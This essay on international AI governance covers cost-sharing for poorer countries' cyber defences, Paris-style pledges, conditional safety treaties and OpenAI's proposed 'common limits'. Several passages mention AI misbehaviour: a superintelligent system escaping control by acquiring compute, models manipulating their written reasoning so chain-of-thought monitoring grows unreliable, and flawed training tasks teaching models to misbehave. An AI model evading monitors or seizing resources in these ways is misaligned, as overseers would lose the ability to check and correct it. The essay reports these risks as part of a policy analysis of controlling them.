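Suppose a defence programme costs a country 4 and produces benefits worth 10 worldwide. If 80 per cent of the benefit stays at home, the country gains 8 and has good reason to pay for the programme on its own. If the benefit is split evenly among three countries, as with a cut in emissions, the country gains only 3.3 and would rather wait for another country to pay.

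Free riding persists, however. If the programme costs 9, even a country that keeps 80 per cent of the benefit will turn it down, although the three countries together would gain.

### Paying for poorer countries' defences

A poor country may want defences it can't afford. Suppose protecting Corva's hospitals and power grid costs $60 million. Corva would gain $80 million, and Arden and Brell would gain $10 million each because fewer attacks would reach them through Corva's computers. The project is worthwhile, but Corva can raise only $20 million.

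| How to divide the missing $40 million | Arden pays | Brell pays |
|---|---|---|
| By national income | $23.5 million | $16.5 million |
| By who hosts frontier developers | $40 million | $0 |

Corva gets the same protection either way, because a dollar from Brell buys as much as a dollar from Arden. The governments therefore have a total cost to divide, and can argue about what split is fair without changing the result. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities fits AI best here. Every country would be responsible for its own defences, and countries that are richer or profit most from frontier AI would help pay for the others'.

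However, Arden and Brell together gain only $20 million from a contribution of $40 million. Most of the benefit stays in Corva, which makes Corva keen to protect itself but gives donors less reason to help. Climate finance may have the same problem. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that only 27 per cent of it goes to adaptation.

Private money could fill part of the gap. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for work on societal resilience to AI (Woollaston, 2026, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*). This resembles the principle that whoever creates a risk should pay for protection against it, except that the foundation chose the amount itself. Woollaston also reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500 per cent in a year. Donors can easily stretch a fashionable term to cover projects they already wanted to fund,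 so governments that share out costs would need to agree on what counts as resilience work.

### When resilience is not enough

Most of these defences rely on enough of society still working after an attack to respond. Backup generators help when the main grid fails, and a country can rerun a manipulated election if people still control the government.

A sufficiently capable AI system outside human control might leave society little ability to respond. In Kasirzadeh's account of the decisive route to catastrophe, a superintelligent system acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more. It can reach factories, energy grids and every other important part of society, and nothing naturally limits its growth. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers, but that works only while the agencies can still overrule the AI.

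Adaptation also relies on learning from mistakes. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, and they conclude that such risks require prevention.

Kapoor and colleagues would question how easily any system could get that far, since they reject the view that superintelligence will overcome every practical obstacle. If they are right, even a very capable system would depend for some time on people and institutions that could resist it. Well-maintained software might also stop it from spreading to other computers. But defences that work against criminals with last year's model may fail against a system more capable than any the defenders have, and the defenders cannot safely test them against such a system in advance.

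Mengesha wants much more investment in resilience but still thinks prevention deserves priority for existential risks. Even if Arden paid for every hospital and power station in Corva, it would still have to keep its own developer's models under control.

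## Where Paris-style pledges could apply to AI

Countries would probably need different agreements to pay for hospital defences in Corva and to control a developer in Arden. Two proposals modelled partly on climate treaties cover both tasks. Some parts of them would suit Paris-style pledges, which each party sets for itself.

### Two proposals that borrow from climate treaties

Palacio's *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (August 2026) takes voluntary commitments, regular updates, reliable measurement and pressure between members from the climate treaty. She adds testing, limits and verification from nuclear arms control, because countries that distrust each other need more than promises. But she notes that AI is more widespread than nuclear technology, that its output is hard to verify and that software spreads easily. These differences would make the arms-control measures harder to apply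 to AI than to nuclear weapons. For example, a stolen model fits on a few disks, so inspectors would have more trouble finding it than a uranium plant.

Palacio's proposed agreement would define frontier models and set thresholds for closer scrutiny. Developers would have to report incidents, protect model weights and let outsiders test the most dangerous systems. Unlike the Paris Agreement, it would let political bodies impose consequences on parties that ignored their commitments, though she does not say what those consequences would be or why a powerful state would accept them.

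*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes an AI treaty with the legal structure of the 1992 climate convention. Governments would first agree on aims and principles, then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems, as they did at Kyoto. The paper lists nine possible protocols, ranging from poorer countries' access to AI to its military use, and recommends an early one on safety. Every state that signed the safety protocol would enforce common standards, open its AI facilities to monitoring and forbid systems that put the world at unacceptable risk. The rules would depend on how dangerous a system is.

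| Risk to the world | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may build or run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build it until better safety methods exist |

These rules don't divide anything between countries. As an example of how much risk a society might accept, Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention nuclear plants, each of which must typically keep its chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. If 100 plants only just meet that limit, the chance that at least one suffers such damage is about 1 per cent a year. Governments that set a similar limit for each AI developer would have to tighten it as the number of developers grew, or the total risk would rise.

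### What a country can usefully pledge alone

One way to sort the elements of these proposals is to ask what a measure would achieve if no other country adopted it.

| Measure | Effect if only one country acts | Suitable agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training people to evaluate models | The world has more testers | Pledge |
| Reporting AI incidents | Other countries can learn from the reports | Pledge |
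| Repairing shared software | Every user can install the repair | Pledge |
| Paying for poorer countries' defences | The recipients are safer | Pledge |
| Limiting capabilities or training | A rival can build the model instead | Common limit |
| Protecting model weights | Thieves can steal a similar model elsewhere | Common minimum |

The case against Paris-style pledges is less clear for the security of model weights than for limits on training. A developer that protects its weights also keeps its secrets from competitors, so it is less tempted to break a security agreement than an agreement to stop training. A government can also reduce the danger from its own developers by raising its security standard, even if other governments don't raise theirs. But security is still a weakest-link good among developers with similarly dangerous models.

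Palacio wants independent testing of the most dangerous systems. Any country can pledge to hire testers, but a pledge to make frontier developers give them access matters most when it comes from the governments that host those developers.

### A specimen pledge

Suppose Brell, the middle-income country, promises to repair software faster. It has no frontier developer, but its hospitals and power companies are slow to install security fixes. The pledge could have five parts:

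1. **Indicator.** Brell measures the share of computers in hospitals and power companies that install critical fixes within 14 days.
2. **Baseline.** Auditors list 200,000 such computers in 2026 and find that 80,000 of them, or 40 per cent, meet the deadline.
3. **Report.** Brell promises to reach 70 per cent by the end of 2028. Each year it publishes the percentage and the numbers behind it.
4. **Review.** Inspectors from Arden and Corva check a random sample of the computers and publish what they find.
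5. **Renewal.** Brell sets a higher target every two years.

The five years Paris allows between targets is too long for a field where attackers' tools improve so quickly. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, likewise expects any AI standard to need revisiting within a year or two.

Suppose that by 2028 the number of computers meeting the deadline has reached 100,000, which is progress but far short of Brell's target. The ministry then decides not to count 60,000 old machines that it describes as "awaiting replacement". Only 2,000 of these had met the deadline.

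| | Computers counted | Repaired on time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 2026 | 200,000 | 80,000 | 40% |
| Honest result, 2028 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Result without the old machines | 140,000 | 98,000 | 70% |

Brell meets its target without repairing any more computers, and the machines it left out are the ones an attacker would most like to find. To prevent this, the inspectors could draw their sample from the original list and treat any doubtful machine as unrepaired. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend a similar approach to deciding how much of a company's computing power goes into making AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities, and would rather include a harmless activity than miss one that matters.

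Other tricks are harder to catch. Brell could choose an unusually bad year as its baseline, classify fewer flaws as critical or set a target it expected to reach anyway. The indicator can also create a bad incentive even when Brell reports it honestly. Once a hospital has missed the 14-day deadline, installing the fix no longer improves the national figure, so the hospital may leave it for months. Brell should therefore also report how many computers have gone more than 90 days without a fix.

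The inspectors may also be too lenient. Harvard International Review suggests that governments hesitate to punish others for missing climate targets because this may draw attention to their own failures. Arden's inspectors may likewise go easy on Brell because they know Brell's inspectors will visit Arden next. Requiring them to publish the results for each sampled computer would make leniency harder.

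A pledge on incident reporting would need a different indicator. A country that looks harder for AI incidents will find more of them, so a promise to reduce the number of reports would reward officials for not looking. Countries would do better to promise that hospitals and companies will report incidents within a fixed time, and to check this by comparing their internal records with what they sent the government.

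### The conditional AI safety treaty

However well Brell kept its pledge, Arden's developer could still build whatever it liked. Restricting the developer requires mutual restraint between Arden and its rivals. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and designed a treaty of this kind. They call it conditional because developers could continue to train powerful models only if these passed certain checks:

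1. Governments agree on an amount of computing power above which they regulate the training of a model.
2. Public safety institutes test each model above that threshold while it is still in training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited auditors examine the developer's security and management.
3. If the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the developer's government makes it pause.
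4. Governments check on one another by tracking chip sales, having cloud companies report how much computing power their customers use, monitoring data centres remotely and inspecting sites.

Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would have to include the United States and China. Each country could then accept a pause knowing that the other's developers faced the same rules.

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating models at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ calculations to 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times as many. Any fixed threshold would also become too lenient. If better methods halved the computing power needed each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations today would take only an eighth as many in three years and fall below a 10²⁵ threshold. Scholefield and colleagues would leave revisions to the safety institutes.

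A more serious problem is that the proposal leaves the burden of proof unclear, and negotiators who didn't settle it would have agreed on very little. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but developers pause only if the institutes determine that it does. With today's tests, many models would probably meet neither standard. Britain's institute accepts that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. A model that does poorly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge probably can't help anyone make a weapon, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. Developers might have to pause often if they had to prove safety, but hardly ever if the institutes had to prove danger.

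The institutes would also have to trust one another. Scholefield and colleagues expect the most sensitive tests to need security clearance, so each institute may be able to examine only models from its own country. China would then have to accept the American institute's findings about OpenAI's models, and the United States the Chinese institute's findings about DeepSeek's. International inspectors might reduce distrust, at least over data centres and chips.

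### OpenAI's proposed common limits

Developers could also restrain themselves without waiting for a treaty. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that frontier developers promise not to cross "common limits" until they can understand and monitor AI better. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out while it works. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Pachocki considered chain-of-thought monitoring increasingly unreliable, because new models can manipulate their written reasoning or complete some complex tasks without writing any out.

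The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

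Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but had three objections to using loss as the basis for a limit:

- **It misses later training.** Loss measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability measure, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
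- **It is easy to manipulate.** A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse, without making the model any less capable.
- **It could make training riskier.** Developers might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models to misbehave. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

The first and most damaging objection is that a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between the two models.

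*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that comparisons between companies are also difficult. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.625. With a limit of 0.7, only the second model would have crossed it. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference.

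Anthropic has a commercial reason to object, since a careless version of the limit would stop it first. But Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in his reply, which he didn't need to do if he only wanted to obstruct the plan. He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's proposal already mentions "other measurements", so he and Kaplan may not disagree much.

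Developers could instead limit the computing power they use to make AI more capable. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company cuts this share from 66 to 20 per cent of its total and uses more to serve customers. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could cheat under the simplest version of their scheme, but think thorough audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 20 per cent might really be using 26, still much less than 66. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a similar breakdown of the company's computing power, which Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor.

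Whatever the measure, a common limit affects developers unequally. The leader reaches it first, then waits while the others catch up. A leader that is four months ahead loses its whole lead if the safety milestone takes six months to achieve. The company whose restraint matters most therefore has the most to lose, and it will want to be sure its rivals will stop at the limit too.

Fauchet argues that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them. He wants the leading companies to agree on limits and then take them to governments in Washington, Beijing and elsewhere. That order seems sensible, since the companies know best what they can measure. His historical example, that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, is less convincing because several countries went on building more powerful ones for decades. An AI limit would have to stop developers from building something, which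 is harder than stopping them from using it.

### Do pledges lead to binding rules?

Supporters hope pledges will prepare the way for agreements like these. Scholefield and colleagues observe that people may respond to a danger only after it has caused concrete harm, so they want companies to start reporting incidents now. They also think governments can require security audits and make cloud companies identify their customers before any treaty exists. Suppose Brell promised to register every large training run in its data centres. Brell could use the register immediately, and inspectors could later use it to enforce a treaty.

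Pledges that produce nothing of this sort do less to prepare for a treaty. If Brell reports honestly on its hospital computers, other governments may trust it more on software repair, but they learn almost nothing about whether a rival is hiding a training run.

The main argument against pledges is that they take time. Governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol five years after the climate convention, and it did not take effect until 2005. Cass-Beggs and colleagues warned in 2024 that globally dangerous AI could arrive within a few years, yet in November 2026 the UN Secretary-General was still asking governments to develop a framework. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that governments can work on several agreements at once. Large foreign ministries can, but presidents and prime ministers have limited attention, and a summit that ends with dozens of new pledges may make them feel they have dealt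 with the problem.

Pledges can also spread responsibility too thinly, as Blomquist and colleagues fear. If Arden can choose what to promise, it may hire 200 testers and send money to Corva but place no limits on its own developer, and still look like the most generous country on a list of national contributions. Governments could avoid this by negotiating limits separately and not counting other contributions towards them. Climate negotiators can be more flexible, because a country that cuts emissions less at home can pay for equal cuts abroad.

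With that separation, pledges on testing, reporting and repair seem worth making even if they never lead to a treaty. Otherwise, the fear that they would waste time is justified, at least for the few governments that host frontier developers.

### Making it costly to leave

Both pledges and treaties are weak if members can leave without losing anything. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, restricted members' trade with outsiders in the gases it controlled and in some products containing them. An outsider therefore lost more trade as more countries joined. Suppose a country gains 5 by staying out but loses 1 for every member that stops trading with it. It is better off staying out if there are three members, but joining if there are six.

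Members also had reason to carry out the threat, because the restrictions helped keep production of the gases from moving to countries outside the agreement. This made the threat credible in Barrett's sense.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar plan for AI, proposed by Robert Trager and others. An international organisation would certify countries that met its safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The restrictions could work well against a small country tempted to host a reckless developer. They would work much less well against the United States, because countries that refused to buy American AI would lose many of the best models, while American developers would lose only some of their customers. Like the EU's market rules, trade restrictions would do little about models that developers use only internally.

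Chips may be a better source of pressure, because developers need many of them and few companies can make them. But the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so threatening to cut China off has less force than it once had. Restoring some access could instead be a reward for joining. China might then leave the agreement with a stronger AI industry than it had before. Suppliers could reduce that risk by delivering the chips in small batches, each conditional on China passing an inspection.

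A notice period would also help. A country can leave the Paris Agreement one year after giving notice, and the climate changes little in that time. In AI, where leads are often a few months long, a member that left overnight might gain an advantage before anyone could respond. Countries could require six months' notice and keep inspectors in the departing country's data centres until that period ends. These rules would not catch a developer that stayed in the agreement and secretly trained a forbidden model, so early detection is at least as important as the penalty for leaving.
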